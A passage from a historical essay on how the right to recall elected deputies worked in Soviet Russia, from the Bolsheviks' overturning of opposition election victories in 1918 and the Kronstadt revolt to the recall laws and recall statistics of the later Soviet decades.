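These decisions hardly fit the ordinary meaning of recall, because a body that had not elected the deputies was dismissing them on behalf of the voters who had. Those voters had chosen the assembly by universal suffrage, whereas a soviet congress represented only workers, soldiers or peasants. The assembly had also not yet met, so the deputies had done nothing in it that their voters could object to. Lenin's argument about the split in the Social Revolutionary party was a fair reason to hold a new vote among that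 party's supporters, but it did not apply to Milyukov, whose party had not split in this way.

In theses published on 26 December, Lenin argued that the country had moved left since the vote and that the assembly should accept new elections and the soviet government's main policies. Otherwise, he wrote, only revolutionary means could resolve the crisis. The recalls ceased to matter when the assembly was dissolved in January.

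In December, Lenin made a broader promise to a national peasants' congress that if deputies in the soviets did not carry out the people's will, the people could recall them. A Social Democratic delegate replied that Lenin knew this was untrue: "if you do not agree with him, he will scatter you with bayonets".

### The provincial elections of spring 1918

Over the next few months electors tested this promise. Food was running short in the cities, factories were closing, and many soviets still consisted of deputies elected before October, many of whom had left factory work for office jobs. By April 1918, according to a count for the northern region that Shubin cites, only 1.84 per cent of workers took a direct part in the soviets and public organisations.

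Workers began to demand new elections. The Menshevik leader Julius Martov wrote in June that soviets all over the country had resisted these demands, and that the dispute had led to strikes and the armed dispersal of demonstrations in Tula, Yaroslavl and other places. Martov belonged to the losing side, but Shubin's accounts of individual cities largely support his claims.

In Yaroslavl, a textile and railway city on the Volga, voters elected 47 Mensheviks, 13 Social Revolutionaries and 36 Bolsheviks to the soviet in March and early April. On 9 April Red Guards, the Bolsheviks' armed worker units, broke up the new soviet's first session. Workers went on strike and seized weapons at the railway station, though they did not use them against the Bolsheviks. The authorities arrested the opposition's leaders, and after an irregular trial a court banished the chief Menshevik from the province for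 a year. Before the next election, the Bolsheviks took away the railway workers' representation.

In Sormovo, an industrial settlement near Nizhny Novgorod, the Bolsheviks won 15 seats in March and had two allies. The Social Revolutionaries won 13 seats (19 by another count), the Mensheviks won 7, and one deputy had no party. The Bolsheviks and their allies walked out and set up a bureau of the Nizhny Novgorod soviet, which declared itself the Soviet authority in Sormovo. Lenin and his colleague Yakov Sverdlov sent an envoy, Fyodor Raskolnikov, who gathered loyal deputies from the province. These deputies ruled that power belonged to the members of the soviet who supported Soviet power, 17 out of 38 or 44. The majority could keep meeting to discuss trade union matters, the economy and education.

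The Sormovo deputies thus kept their seats and lost their authority, because the provincial soviet and the capital accepted the orders of the minority.

The Mensheviks and Social Revolutionaries won a majority in the Kostroma soviet in late April, but the Bolsheviks there announced that they would not hand power to "counter-revolution". On 23 May the two winning parties led a mass demonstration against Soviet power and the state's grain monopoly. After clashes with the demonstrators, the authorities declared a state of emergency, and the Bolsheviks and Left Social Revolutionaries decided that the soviet could work without its majority. The Saratov soviet had already decided on 2 May to bar deputies who did not recognise Soviet power.

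Voters in these towns completed the first three of the five steps of a revocation. They noticed that they were hungry and badly governed, forced an election and voted. They failed at the fourth step because the people they had voted out controlled the armed men or had the backing of those who did.

Besides wanting to stay in power, the Bolsheviks had a reason for refusing to leave office. Some of the new majorities rejected government by soviets altogether. In Zlatoust, in the Urals, the victorious socialists restored the old city council, and the soviet gave up power. In June a district congress in Nolinsk voted to abolish the power of the soviets there and bring back the zemstvo. A right to replace deputies does not obviously include a right to abolish the body they sit in, or to do so in defiance of the national government.

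This argument fits Zlatoust and Nolinsk better than Yaroslavl, where the Red Guards acted before the soviet could finish its first session. It also left the Bolsheviks to judge which majorities were loyal enough to govern. Pyotr Smidovich, a leading Moscow Bolshevik, saw the danger and told a party conference on 22 June that free re-election had always been the distinguishing feature of the soviets. He asked what would be left without it.

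He was speaking a week after the Central Executive Committee had expelled the Mensheviks and the Social Revolutionaries. The Bolsheviks accused the two parties of helping to organise armed revolts, and won the vote to expel them on 14 June despite opposition from the Left Social Revolutionaries. Under this rule, electors in local soviets could still dismiss a Bolshevik but could no longer lawfully replace him with a member of either of the main opposition parties.

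### Petrograd in June 1918

Petrograd held the last large contested election between 18 and 20 June. Despite the expulsion vote a few days earlier, the authorities still let opposition candidates stand and campaign, but the rules had changed in two ways.

The soviet's leaders, headed by Grigory Zinoviev, abandoned the principle that workers could recall and replace their deputy at any time. Workers at all factories now voted at the same time, after a city-wide campaign. This may have given opposition parties a better chance to campaign, but workers at a single factory who regretted their choice a month later could no longer replace their deputy on their own.

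Second, many seats went to organisations rather than to workers in their factories. Trade unions chose 144 deputies. Each district soviet chose three, and the factory committee of a large plant that had closed could send one. The district soviets had not faced re-election, and the Bolsheviks still held majorities in them from earlier votes. The opposition claimed in its campaign that a Bolshevik official had 500 times the voting power of a factory worker. The historian David Mandel, whom Shubin describes as sympathetic to the Bolsheviks, also found a good many "dead souls" in the electorate.

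Workers in operating factories elected 262 deputies. According to official figures, the Bolsheviks won 127 of these seats, or 48.5 per cent. The Left Social Revolutionaries won 32, the other Social Revolutionaries 46, the Mensheviks 29 and people without a party 28. Even after a hard spring, the Bolsheviks were by far the largest party among these workers, but they needed the seats for organisations to have a majority without allies.

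The factory vote is hard to read as a free choice. Some workers still supported the party, and others feared that their factory would lose its state orders and close if it elected the opposition. An opposition deputy complained afterwards that the soviet did not let his group speak and tolerated them only because they came from large plants. From July the opposition in Petrograd's factories had to work more or less underground.

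### How widespread the opposition's victories were

Historians disagree about how much support the Bolsheviks had lost. Brovkin's *The Menshevik's Political Comeback* studied that spring's elections in the provincial cities. Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, summarises this work and Roy Medvedev's as showing that the Mensheviks and Social Revolutionaries made extensive gains and won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held elections.

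Shubin accepts many of these defeats and adds others, including Bryansk, Rostov, Ufa and Izhevsk. But he describes them as individual places, some of them important, in a country where the Bolsheviks still controlled most soviets. Kontsevoy (2023), in *Party Composition of Regional Authorities in the First Year of the Soviet Era*, found that the Bolsheviks also had a majority at the higher levels. Of the 1,157 delegates he counted at five regional congresses in the first half of 1918, 67.4 per cent were Bolsheviks and 19.5 per cent were Left Social Revolutionaries. All the other parties together had 5.7 per cent.

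The party shares look rather different from one level of the system to another:

| Body in 1918 | Bolsheviks | Left Social Revolutionaries | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 district soviets, March | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| The same count, April to August | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Petrograd soviet, deputies from operating factories, June | 48% | 12% | 39% |
| Moscow regional congress, March | 65% | 25% | 10% |
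| Moscow regional congress, June | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| National congress, July | about 65% | about 31% | about 4% |

The district figures, which Shubin takes from an earlier count, show a larger fall than his phrase about points on the map suggests. But the Bolshevik share at the Moscow regional congress rose between March and June. The region included Yaroslavl, Kostroma and Nizhny Novgorod, so the party's share of the congress grew while it was losing elections in some of the region's cities.

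How delegates reached the higher bodies explains at least part of this. A soviet that Red Guards had dispersed could not send its majority to a congress. Executive committees, rather than local congresses, sent many of the delegations to the national congress in July, and the party that controlled a committee could take every seat. The Left Social Revolutionaries challenged 399 of the Bolsheviks' mandates. Shubin thinks the Bolsheviks would still have had a majority under rules their allies considered fair, partly because a worker's vote counted for more than a peasant's.

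Neither side's evidence settles how the whole country felt. The opposition victories Brovkin cites come from cities that held elections, and these may have been the places where workers were angriest and had forced a vote. The national counts are skewed the other way, because where a soviet refused to hold new elections, the deputies elected in 1917 kept their seats and still counted as Bolsheviks, whatever the workers in their factories now thought of them. Both accounts are compatible with the opposition winning widely where people could vote and holding few seats nationally.

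### Hunger, war and the workers' motives

Rosenberg accepts that the opposition won elections but doubts that its voters were committed to it. He argues that many people who voted for the Mensheviks, and especially for the Left Social Revolutionaries, were looking for "better" Bolsheviks. They wanted food, work and a state that could supply their factories.

His main evidence is the pattern of protest in Petrograd. The end of the war had destroyed the city's arms industry, and by April 1918 employment in metalworking was 74 per cent lower than in January 1917. In March opponents of the Bolsheviks set up a Conference of Factory Representatives, a rival assembly of workers' delegates. At the participating factories for which figures survive, jobs had fallen by an average of 50.5 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent at 36 large factories that stayed away. Textile workers, who were poor but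 mostly still employed, hardly took part.

On 9 May guards in Kolpino, near Petrograd, fired on workers who were protesting about food and jobs. Rosenberg found more than seventy strikes, demonstrations and hostile factory meetings in Petrograd between then and early July. Metalworkers were involved in over three quarters of the protests he catalogued that spring. Yet about forty of the seventy-odd incidents concerned shootings, arrests and other repression, and very few directly concerned wages or unemployment. Job losses may explain who protested better than they explain what the protesters wanted. Their own demands are the most direct evidence of what they wanted.

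Voters' deeper loyalties matter less to the question of recall than to the history of the Menshevik party. Voters do not have to be committed to a replacement to recall a deputy, and those who wanted better Bolsheviks had as much right to dismiss the ones they had as convinced Mensheviks did.

Rosenberg's account raises a difficulty at the fifth step, replacement. Electors can have an effective right of recall and still get nothing from it if the person in the post is not the cause of their trouble. Factory committees, which workers elected to oversee their own plants, were close enough to their electors that they could be replaced often. One complaint from early 1918 was that workers would elect a committee, start grumbling within a week, then hold another meeting, issue new instructions and begin again. A new committee could not obtain coal or orders when there were none.

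The opposition had no convincing answer to the shortages either, and Rosenberg thinks this helps to explain why it could not mobilise workers as the Bolsheviks had in 1917. The Conference called a general strike for 2 July. According to earlier reports, up to 100,000 of the 146,000 workers left in Petrograd supported it. The government made any sign of sympathy with the strike a crime, arrested more people and set up machine guns at railway junctions. Most trains ran as usual. The number of workers who struck under these conditions is weak evidence of how many would have struck without the government's measures.

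Civil war, the other common explanation for the end of contested elections, accounts for some of what happened, since no government readily gives up cities during a war. But the Red Guards dispersed the Yaroslavl soviet in April, before full-scale fighting began. Shubin adds that preparations for the vote to expel the two parties started in early June, before the Social Revolutionaries formed a rival government on the Volga and while the parties' part in the revolts was still unclear. He concludes that they were expelled more because of the general situation of civil war than because of anything they had done.

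The refusal to accept election results probably also made the war worse. In July an uprising broke out in Yaroslavl, where the dispersal had affected the workers' mood. Workers also took a large part in the Urals revolts, the largest of which centred on Izhevsk, another town where the Bolsheviks had lost an election. Lenin had told his colleagues in 1917 that a right of recall would let a simple vote achieve what otherwise took a revolution. In these towns, armed revolt followed elections whose results the Bolsheviks had refused to accept.

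### From July 1918 to Kronstadt

The Left Social Revolutionaries rose against the Bolsheviks on 6 July, during the national congress of soviets, and lost. From then on the Bolsheviks decided whom to admit to the congress and in what numbers. On 10 July the congress adopted the constitution, and Article 78 included the right of recall at any time. That right therefore became national law within a month of Petrograd's leaders dropping it in their own city. By the end of the year, Shubin writes, the practice of effectively appointing soviet members had spread to the provinces.

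Electors still knew that their deputies were supposed to answer to them. Late in 1918, villagers in the Demyansk district, south of Petrograd, gathered to demand a new election because their rural soviet's term had run out. They told its chairman to step down at once. According to their written complaint, he came into the corridor with a revolver, shouted that he would die before he left his post, and began shooting into the crowd.

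The party could remove officials more readily than voters could, though not always quickly. In April 1918 the Communist committee in the city of Kaluga voted to dismiss and arrest the head of the provincial government, P. Vitolin, after he led a drunken search of a monastery. He lost his post within two days. But his supporters formed a provincial party committee, which backed him by six votes to five, and he continued to run the province for a while. The affair ended when he was sent to the front to edit an army newspaper. Electors took no part, and the outcome depended on which party committee prevailed.

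In 1919 and 1920 the government let some Mensheviks back into the soviets under strict control, with a Communist majority guaranteed. The Kronstadt sailors rebelled against this arrangement in March 1921. Their first demand was immediate new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, with freedom to campaign beforehand. They said the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of the workers and peasants.

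Few places had done more than Kronstadt to bring the Bolsheviks to power. In the autumn of 1917 its electors chose 100 Bolsheviks and 75 Left Social Revolutionaries for a soviet of about 285, and most of the deputies without a party sympathised with them. In 1921 the sailors there demanded a new election. On paper they could have had one without rebelling, because the constitution gave deputies three-month terms and let electors recall them sooner. The government responded to the demand by sending troops across the ice to retake the base.

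## What Soviet law said about recalling a deputy

Soviet law kept some form of the right of recall long after Kronstadt. The legal texts show which steps electors could take on their own and which required the help of an official body. The procedure became far more detailed over the decades, but in Russia, the largest republic, electors lost the right to start a recall.

### From 1918 to 1956

Article 78 of the 1918 constitution did not specify who should call a recall meeting, how many votes a recall needed or who would confirm the result. Electors may have managed without such rules while a deputy came from a single factory or regiment, since they could meet again.

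More detailed rules followed in the 1920s. *Zasada odwołalności w systemie przedstawicielskim PRL*, by the Polish jurist Jarosz, describes an instruction that the presidium of the USSR's Central Executive Committee issued on 26 November 1927. It gave four grounds for recall: repeatedly missing meetings, refusing the soviet's assignments, ignoring the electors' instructions and behaving in a way unworthy of a deputy. Only the electors could recall a deputy. A soviet could declare a member's seat vacant only if the member had resigned or lost the right to vote. Later laws in the republics allowed, and sometimes required, a soviet to ask the electors to recall a deputy, but the electors still made the decision.

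According to *Soviet Deputy* (1973), by the Soviet jurist Bezuglov, a Central Executive Committee resolution of 23 July 1928 developed the right of recall further, and Russian regulations of 1931 and 1933 let village and city soviets put a recall to the electors. Bezuglov adds that earlier legislation on local soviets had let as few as ten electors raise the question themselves. Ten villagers who did so during the forced collectivisation of the early 1930s would have been acting lawfully but at serious risk.

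Article 142 of the 1936 constitution again allowed recall at any time and left the procedure to other laws. The same constitution moved elections from workplaces to territorial constituencies, so the existing recall rules no longer fitted the way people voted. According to Bezuglov, the old rules became outdated and some recalls were "of a rather improvised character".

Nobody replaced these rules for two decades. At the 1956 party congress Kliment Voroshilov, the formal head of state, admitted, "We do not always adhere to the constitutional provision" on recall, and partly blamed the lack of proper rules. His "we" is odd, because he was speaking to party delegates and the constitution left recall to the electors, though he may only have been speaking loosely.

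### The procedure after 1959

The Moldavian republic adopted rules for recalling local deputies at the end of 1957. On 30 October 1959 the USSR's Supreme Soviet passed a law on recalling its own members, and the republics passed similar laws for their supreme and local soviets. The United Nations' *Yearbook on Human Rights for 1959* (1961) prints the original law. A new constitution restated the right in 1977, in Article 107, and the Supreme Soviet amended the recall law in April 1979. The amended version, in Progress Publishers' *Legislative Acts of the USSR 1977-1979* (1981), set out these steps for a member of the Supreme Soviet:

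1. An organisation or a workplace raised the question of recall. It had to tell the deputy its reasons, and the deputy could answer in person or in writing.
2. It sent its decision to the Presidium, the small body that acted for the Supreme Soviet between sessions. The Presidium passed the papers to the Credentials Commission of the deputy's chamber. If the request met the legal requirements, the Presidium set a date for a vote.
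3. Representatives of the party, the trade unions, other organisations and workplaces formed a commission to supervise the vote in the constituency. Depending on the chamber and the place, either the executive committee of a soviet or the presidium of a republic's supreme soviet approved its members.
4. Electors met at workplaces, on collective farms, in military units and where they lived. They discussed the recall and voted by a show of hands.
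5. Each meeting sent its minutes to the commission within three days, and the commission added up the votes. The deputy lost the seat if a majority of all the electors in the constituency, including those who had stayed away, had voted for recall.

For a local deputy, the executive committee of the soviet took the Presidium's place.

Bezuglov insists that both bodies checked only whether the right kind of group had raised the question, whether it had a quorum and whether the deputy had been able to reply, and that neither judged whether a complaint was justified. The 1979 amendment makes this less certain, because it brought in the Credentials Commission and set no limit on what the commission's conclusions could cover.

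The law also gave the Presidium no deadline for checking the request and setting a date, although a meeting of electors had three days to send in its minutes and the commission had five days to publish the result. Complaints about the commission went to the Presidium, but the law did not mention complaints about the Presidium. The law did not guarantee anyone the right to campaign for the recall until the Presidium had set a date.

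A factory's workforce could start a recall, but it could not call the electors together, even if the Presidium let its request proceed. The law gave that task to public organisations, such as the party, the trade unions, the youth league and cooperatives. A workforce did not count as a public organisation, so it needed one to arrange the vote.

Recall required a majority of all the electors in a district, so it would have taken a good deal of organising. In a district of 1,000 electors, if 600 came to the meetings, 501 of them, or more than 83 per cent, had to vote for recall. In a far larger Supreme Soviet constituency, with 150,000 electors, 75,001 people would have had to raise their hands. At 500 people per meeting, that would have meant 151 meetings, even if everyone present voted for recall. Probably only an organisation with branches in most workplaces could carry a recall through.

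The recall law had no article on replacing the deputy. Bezuglov had argued in 1973 that removal and the election of a successor should be covered by one law, as they had been in Article 78. The 1978 electoral law, also printed by Progress Publishers, required a by-election within three months unless less than a year of the term remained, in which case the seat stayed vacant until the next general election. The bodies that could nominate a successor were almost exactly those that could initiate a recall, starting with the party.

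Meanwhile, terms had grown much longer than the three months of 1918. The *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Supreme Soviet of the USSR, 1977) set terms of five years for the Supreme Soviet and two and a half years for local soviets. A failed recall could now leave electors with a bad deputy for years, rather than for a few weeks as in 1918.

### Who could start a recall

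The laws listed Communist Party organisations first among those who could start a recall, followed by trade unions, cooperatives, the youth league and other organisations, each acting through its official bodies. Meetings of workers and soldiers came next. The 1959 law also included meetings of peasants in their villages, but the 1979 version replaced these with "work collectives", the staff of an enterprise or farm. From then on, people who merely lived in the same place could not start the recall of a Supreme Soviet deputy, even though deputies represented geographical areas.

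An organisation needed far fewer people to raise the question of recall. Bezuglov gives the example of the bureau of a youth league district committee, a handful of officials who could do this in one sitting. The bureau hears a report from a deputy who belongs to the league, finds the deputy's work unsatisfactory and decides to raise the question of recall.

The rules for recalling local deputies varied by republic. Bezuglov writes that Ukraine, Byelorussia and some other republics let general meetings of electors start a recall, while Russia, Azerbaijan, Lithuania and Tajikistan did not. But the Ukrainian law of 20 November 1959, as printed in the United Nations yearbook, lists workplace, village and military meetings and not general meetings of electors. Ukraine may have added them later, or Bezuglov may have had the village meetings in mind.

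The gap in the Russian law mattered most when deputies reported on their work. The 1977 constitution required them to report to their constituents, which gave electors a regular chance to notice problems. But if a deputy in a Russian town could not explain at such a meeting why half the street still had no water, the audience could complain but not start a recall. Someone would have to persuade a workplace or an organisation to do it.

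Bezuglov thought the people at these meetings should have the right. He wanted a minimum number, to protect deputies from "unruly persons" with personal grudges, and thought the old figure of ten was too low, though he did not suggest another. He also wanted the soviet itself to be able to ask for a recall. This would not have given electors more control, but he thought it would help the soviet discipline members who neglected the work it gave them.

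The local procedure also gave a great deal of power to the executive committee. In Ukraine the committee could call the electors' meetings. It checked the request, ordered the vote, approved the commission that counted the votes and heard complaints about that commission. Its members were themselves deputies, and the law made no exception for them, so the recall of a member would have depended on that member's colleagues. Lenin had warned in 1917 against leaving new elections only to the body that would face them.

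### What counted as a reason

Under the 1959 law, electors could recall a deputy who had "failed to justify their confidence" or had acted in a way unworthy of the office. The first ground was broad enough to cover almost anything, including a disagreement about policy, so the law came close to recall in its pure form.

Bezuglov wanted narrower grounds for recall. He argued that those who raised the question should cite particular acts or failures and name the duties the deputy had broken, since the deputy could not otherwise answer the charge. This is fair to the deputy, but it makes recall more like a penalty for misconduct. Under his rule, electors could not have recalled an honest, hard-working deputy simply because they wanted a different policy.

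The constitution gave them little more guidance. Article 103 required deputies to be guided by the interests of the state, to take their constituents' needs into account, and to work to carry out their constituents' instructions. Article 102 left it to the soviets to examine those instructions and take them into account in their plans and budgets. A deputy who put the state's plan ahead of a street's water supply could therefore claim to have done what the constitution required.

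### Voting by a show of hands

Soviet citizens elected deputies by secret ballot and recalled them by a show of hands. Article 99 of the 1977 constitution called any control over how people voted in an election "inadmissible", but neither it nor Article 107 required recall votes to be secret.

Jurists had argued about the voting method while the recall law was still a bill. Some wanted recall to follow the same procedure as an election, with a secret ballot. Jarosz describes a school of legal thought that treats recall as the reverse of an election, which would support using the same method for both. Others in the Soviet debate thought a secret ballot suited elections, in which people placed their trust in someone, but a simpler show of hands was enough to withdraw it. This distinction is hard to justify, since voting against a deputy in public is riskier than voting for one.

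Bezuglov accepted that a show of hands was easier to organise, but thought that was a poor reason to use it for such an important decision. He wrote that open voting might "prevent free expression of opinion" owing to "various subjective and objective circumstances". He did not name the circumstances, but a worker who had to vote in front of the factory manager and the party secretary would have known what he meant. His book came from a state publisher and praises Soviet democracy throughout, which gave him reason to be vague and makes his objection more credible.

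If the party wanted a deputy removed, open voting also made it harder for electors to keep the deputy in office. It favoured whoever organised the meeting, and under the 1979 law an informal group of electors could not organise one.

His other criticism was that workplace meetings missed pensioners and electors who worked outside the constituency, while workers who lived elsewhere could vote on a deputy who did not represent them. The law also allowed meetings where people lived, which pensioners could attend, but the organisers chose where to hold meetings.

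Workplace meetings also made the count unreliable. The minutes had to record the number of people present and the votes for and against, but not the voters' names. The commission had to decide whether a majority of the constituency's own electors had voted for recall, but the figures did not show whether someone had voted at the factory and again at a meeting near home, or how many votes came from outside the constituency. The 1979 amendments, made six years after Bezuglov's book, did not change this.

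### Secret ballots in other socialist countries

Bezuglov contrasts the Soviet rules with those of Yugoslavia, Romania and Poland, where recall followed the same procedure as an election and the ballot was always secret. In East Germany and Bulgaria, according to Jarosz, the representative body made the final decision, not the voters. The East German parliament removed its own members at the request of voters' meetings called by a committee of the National Front, the official alliance of parties and organisations. In Bulgaria the request came from the organisation that had nominated the member.

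Jarosz's account of Poland shows that a secret ballot achieved little on its own. The Polish constitution of 1952 gave voters the right to recall members of parliament and local councillors, but it contained no procedure for doing so. Parliament set up a committee to draft one, and in November 1956 heard that the drafts were not ready. In 1957 it passed rules for councillors at every level. Eight years later, when Jarosz wrote, parliament still had no rules for recalling its own members, and voters had never used the rules for councillors.

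He blames much of this on another part of the same 1957 law, which let councils remove their own members. A council had to expel a councillor who had committed certain crimes, broken the oath of office or flagrantly disgraced the position, and could expel one who had avoided council work for six months. These grounds covered most of the reasons voters were likely to have for a recall. One member of parliament had recommended this as a way to remove unworthy people quickly, without involving thousands or even tens of thousands of voters. In three years the councils expelled 2,926 members, about 1.6 per cent of the total. Nearly three quarters of them sat on the smallest councils, those of rural communes and settlements.

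Jarosz objected to the voters having no part in removing these councillors, not to the removal itself. In a recall, the organisation that had put a councillor forward would have had to explain its mistake to the voters and persuade them to correct it. He wanted to abolish the council's power to expel councillors and let it only propose a recall.

Legal texts are therefore better evidence of what electors could not do than of what they could. The Russian law alone shows that a group of pensioners could not lawfully start the recall of their local deputy. The Polish constitution seemed to let voters recall a member of parliament, but they had no way to do it. The absence of a rule can also mislead. Just before the 1957 law, Polish councillors could be legally removed in mid-term only in the rural communes, but Jarosz reports that getting unwanted councillors elsewhere to resign had been fairly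 common.

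## How often Soviet deputies were recalled, and who decided it

### The surviving counts

Some Soviet deputies were recalled, and in the early 1930s a great many were. The highest rates come from an unsigned reply to a question about recall that tuomas (2020) posted on the forum History Stack Exchange. According to the reply, 10.1 per cent of village deputies were recalled in 1931 and 17 per cent in 1932. These are the weakest figures in the record because the reply links to a piece of research without naming its author or title.

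Later figures are far lower, and their sources are clearer. Bezuglov took his totals for local soviets, 541 recalls in 1968 and 476 in 1970, from a Soviet journal. Totals for 1960 to 1980 reportedly come from a commentary on the constitution published in Moscow in 1982.

| Period | Deputies who lost their seats through recall | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 10.1% of village deputies | Forum reply to tuomas | Unsigned, with no named study and no absolute numbers |
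| 1932 | 17.0% of village deputies | The same reply | The same |
| 1968 | 541 local deputies | Bezuglov, from a Soviet journal | Official count of successful recalls, with nothing on who began them |
| 1970 | 476 local deputies | The same | The same |
| 1960–1980 | More than 7,000 local deputies, 123 members of the republics' supreme soviets, 12 members of the USSR Supreme Soviet | Soviet commentary of 1982 | Known at second hand, with no yearly figures |

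Bezuglov puts the number of deputies at more than two million, so recall removed less than 0.024 per cent of them in 1970. A fair comparison with 1931 should cover only the smallest soviets. Kravchik (2025) reports in *Institutes of Soviet Representative Democracy* that village and settlement soviets had almost 1.5 million deputies. Recall removed 342 of them in 1970, or about 0.023 per cent. If the forum figure is right, the rate in the villages was more than 400 times higher in 1931.

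### What a rate can and cannot show

The rate of recall could be low because deputies were good, because the threat of recall kept them honest, or because electors could not use the right. Less obviously, bad deputies may have left by some other route, or deputies may have had so little power that nobody bothered to remove them. A high rate could result from alert electors or from a purge.

The number of recalls alone doesn't show how well recall worked. The number of recalls that electors bring about is roughly the number of bad deputies multiplied by *q*, the chance that a warranted recall succeeds. Even if electors brought about all 476 recalls in 1970, *q* could have been 0.95 if there were 500 bad deputies, or less than 0.01 if there were 50,000. If officials arranged some of the recalls, *q* was even lower for the same number of bad deputies.

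Choosing between these readings requires knowing who proposed the recalls and whether the party had already turned against the deputies. It would help even more to know whether electors ever removed a deputy the party supported, or kept one it wanted removed.

The counts allow one test of whether electors were behind the recalls. If they were, recall should have been more common among local deputies, because it took less effort. Villagers knew their deputy and could meet in one room, while recalling a member of the Supreme Soviet took tens of thousands of votes by show of hands. Yet the Supreme Soviet, with about 1,500 members, had 12 recalls in twenty years, or 0.04 per cent of members a year. Local deputies were recalled at less than half that rate, with an average of about 350 recalls a year out of two million deputies.

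Twelve cases are too few to prove that recall was more common at the top. But nothing in them indicates that having to organise tens of thousands of people made it rarer, which suggests that the organisers did not find this difficult.

In 1970, local soviets above the village and settlement level had more than 500,000 deputies, of whom 134 were recalled, at most 0.027 per cent. The rate in the villages was about the same, so electors who lived close to their deputy do not seem to have been more likely to recall them.

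### The village recalls of 1931 and 1932

According to the forum reply to tuomas, 79.8 per cent of the village recalls were for inactivity, 15.5 per cent for "distorting the party line" and 3.3 per cent for being a class enemy. Nearly a fifth of the recalled deputies lost their seats on openly political grounds, and villagers seem unlikely to have been the ones to notice that a deputy had distorted the party line.

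Deputies could be recalled for inactivity, which included missing the soviet's meetings. They also kept their ordinary jobs, where managers frowned on absence, and this made meetings harder to attend. An official who wanted to remove a deputy could therefore have easily found a reason, even though inactivity sounds more like a complaint from electors than from officials.

The rules of the time also made recall much easier than it later became. A meeting was valid if 40 per cent of the electors attended, so if a simple majority of those present was enough, just over 20 per cent of the electorate could remove a deputy. After 1959, it took more than 50 per cent of the electorate. An instruction of October 1925 proposed giving the empty seat to a reserve candidate from the original election, so the organisers would not have to hold a new vote and the electors would have no say in the replacement.

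People voted by a show of hands. Salamatova (2013), in *The Electoral System of Soviet Russia, 1918–1936*, argues that the Bolsheviks brought back open voting to control how people behaved at elections, and that voters who feared the consequences often kept their opinions to themselves. Soviet jurists replied that voters in a proletarian state had nothing to fear, but peasants in 1931 had good reason to be afraid, because the state was forcing them into collective farms.

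The definition of a class enemy also changed. Salamatova shows that the government changed the list of people without voting rights from one election to the next. In 1925, when economic policy was more liberal, small traders and small proprietors counted as working people, but a year later many of them no longer did.

Easy recall rules would have helped angry villagers as well as officials, so they do not show who was behind the recalls. The regional figures are better evidence. In the Leningrad region 59 per cent of village deputies lost their seats, at least three times the rate elsewhere, though the forum reply does not make clear in which year. Worse deputies might explain some of the gap, but a campaign by the regional authorities would explain its size more easily.

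Bezuglov, who had no wish to embarrass the Soviet state, agrees that recall began as a political weapon. He writes that in the early years of Soviet power electors used it to "drive the hostile elements out of the Soviets", although the purpose he describes was the government's.

Some villages were no doubt glad to lose a deputy who never did anything. Only the minutes of the meetings could show how many of these recalls began with a complaint from the village.

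### Stavropol and Khaidarov

In two cases after 1959, recall followed criticism or dismissal by the party. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, criticised the leadership of the Stavropol territory in southern Russia, and deputies from the territory then lost their seats through recall. A. Khaidarov was a member of the Soviet of Nationalities, one of the two chambers of the Supreme Soviet, and the first secretary of a regional party committee. His recall as a deputy began only after the party had dismissed him as first secretary for "mistakes". Kravchik, who describes both cases, concludes that the party used recall to discipline deputies.

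Kravchik writes that party and soviet bodies controlled every stage of recall. He mentions no deputy whom electors removed while the party still backed him, and none whom they kept against its wishes. If electors had been free to act on what they noticed, they should sometimes have noticed before the party did, and sometimes disagreed with it. In Khaidarov's case, electors may not have known what he had done until the party dismissed him, and may then have wanted him out of the Supreme Soviet too. If so, the party's action helped them with the first step, noticing.

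These cases involve prominent people, and Khrushchev probably had no opinion on most of the 7,000 local deputies. The best evidence on ordinary deputies is a remark by the jurist Bezuglov that most recalls were for breaking legal or moral norms at work or in everyday life, even if the deputy had been doing his job in the soviet. This troubled Bezuglov as a jurist, because he thought deputies should in theory answer only for their duties as deputies. He explained that Soviet people expected their representatives to set an example in everything.

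So the typical recalled deputy may have been a farm manager who stole or a foreman who drank. Electors may well have agreed with many of these recalls, and perhaps asked for some. But a foreman's drinking has little to do with how he represents his district. Recall was mainly supposed to let electors remove a deputy who acted against their interests in the soviet, and by Bezuglov's account it was not usually used for that.

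### Deputies' reports to their electors

Electors would have had to know what their deputy did to want a recall for political reasons. The law required local deputies to report to their electors at least twice a year. In most republics, the executive committee set the date of the meetings for these reports, found a room, made sure people came and kept the minutes.

Kravchik found deputies' reports from the Leningrad region that all followed the same pattern. The deputy declared loyalty to the party's decisions and listed many statistics on the economic plan. The reports mentioned electors' requests briefly, if at all, for example by stating that the soviet had accepted 95 and fulfilled 38. People had asked for bathhouses, hospitals, road repairs and better supplies to the shops, but such totals didn't show which requests had been fulfilled. Kravchik thinks the reports had come to serve higher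 authorities, who wanted proof that the meetings had taken place.

Bezuglov complained about group reports at the time. Organisers often brought together electors from several constituencies to hear several deputies, who might belong to soviets at different levels. Sometimes only one or two of the deputies spoke. He wrote that the audience stayed passive and that its judgment of the deputies was a formality. He wanted to abolish group reports because each deputy was supposed to answer personally to the people of one constituency.

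Attendance figures are a poor guide to how much electors learned. Kravchik writes that 52 million people took part in 32,787 reporting meetings in 1977. That would be almost 1,600 people per meeting, and far too few meetings for some two million local deputies to each report twice a year, as required, unless more than a hundred reported at a time. The number of meetings probably covers only part of the country or one kind of soviet.

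Soviet citizens actively brought requests and complaints to their soviets. By Kravchik's figures, people in the Leningrad region made 27,804 spoken and 6,044 written requests or complaints to their village soviets in 1982 and 1983. City soviets received about 23,000 more, and the regional soviet more than 8,000. The total was about 65,000 in one region, compared with a few hundred recalls a year in the whole country.

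People had grievances and were willing to raise them with officials. They may have avoided recall because it was risky or because they could not organise it, but they may also have had nothing to gain from it. A complaint might get a roof repaired, whereas a new deputy would have had no more money for roofs than the old one. Kravchik describes the sessions of the soviets as often ceremonial, while the executive committees ran things on instructions from the party. If the deputies had little power, electors would have had little reason to replace them and might rarely have done so, even if they had been free to.

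### The official explanation

Bezuglov's simpler explanation for the low numbers is that few deputies need to be recalled, because electors send "their finest representatives" to the soviets.

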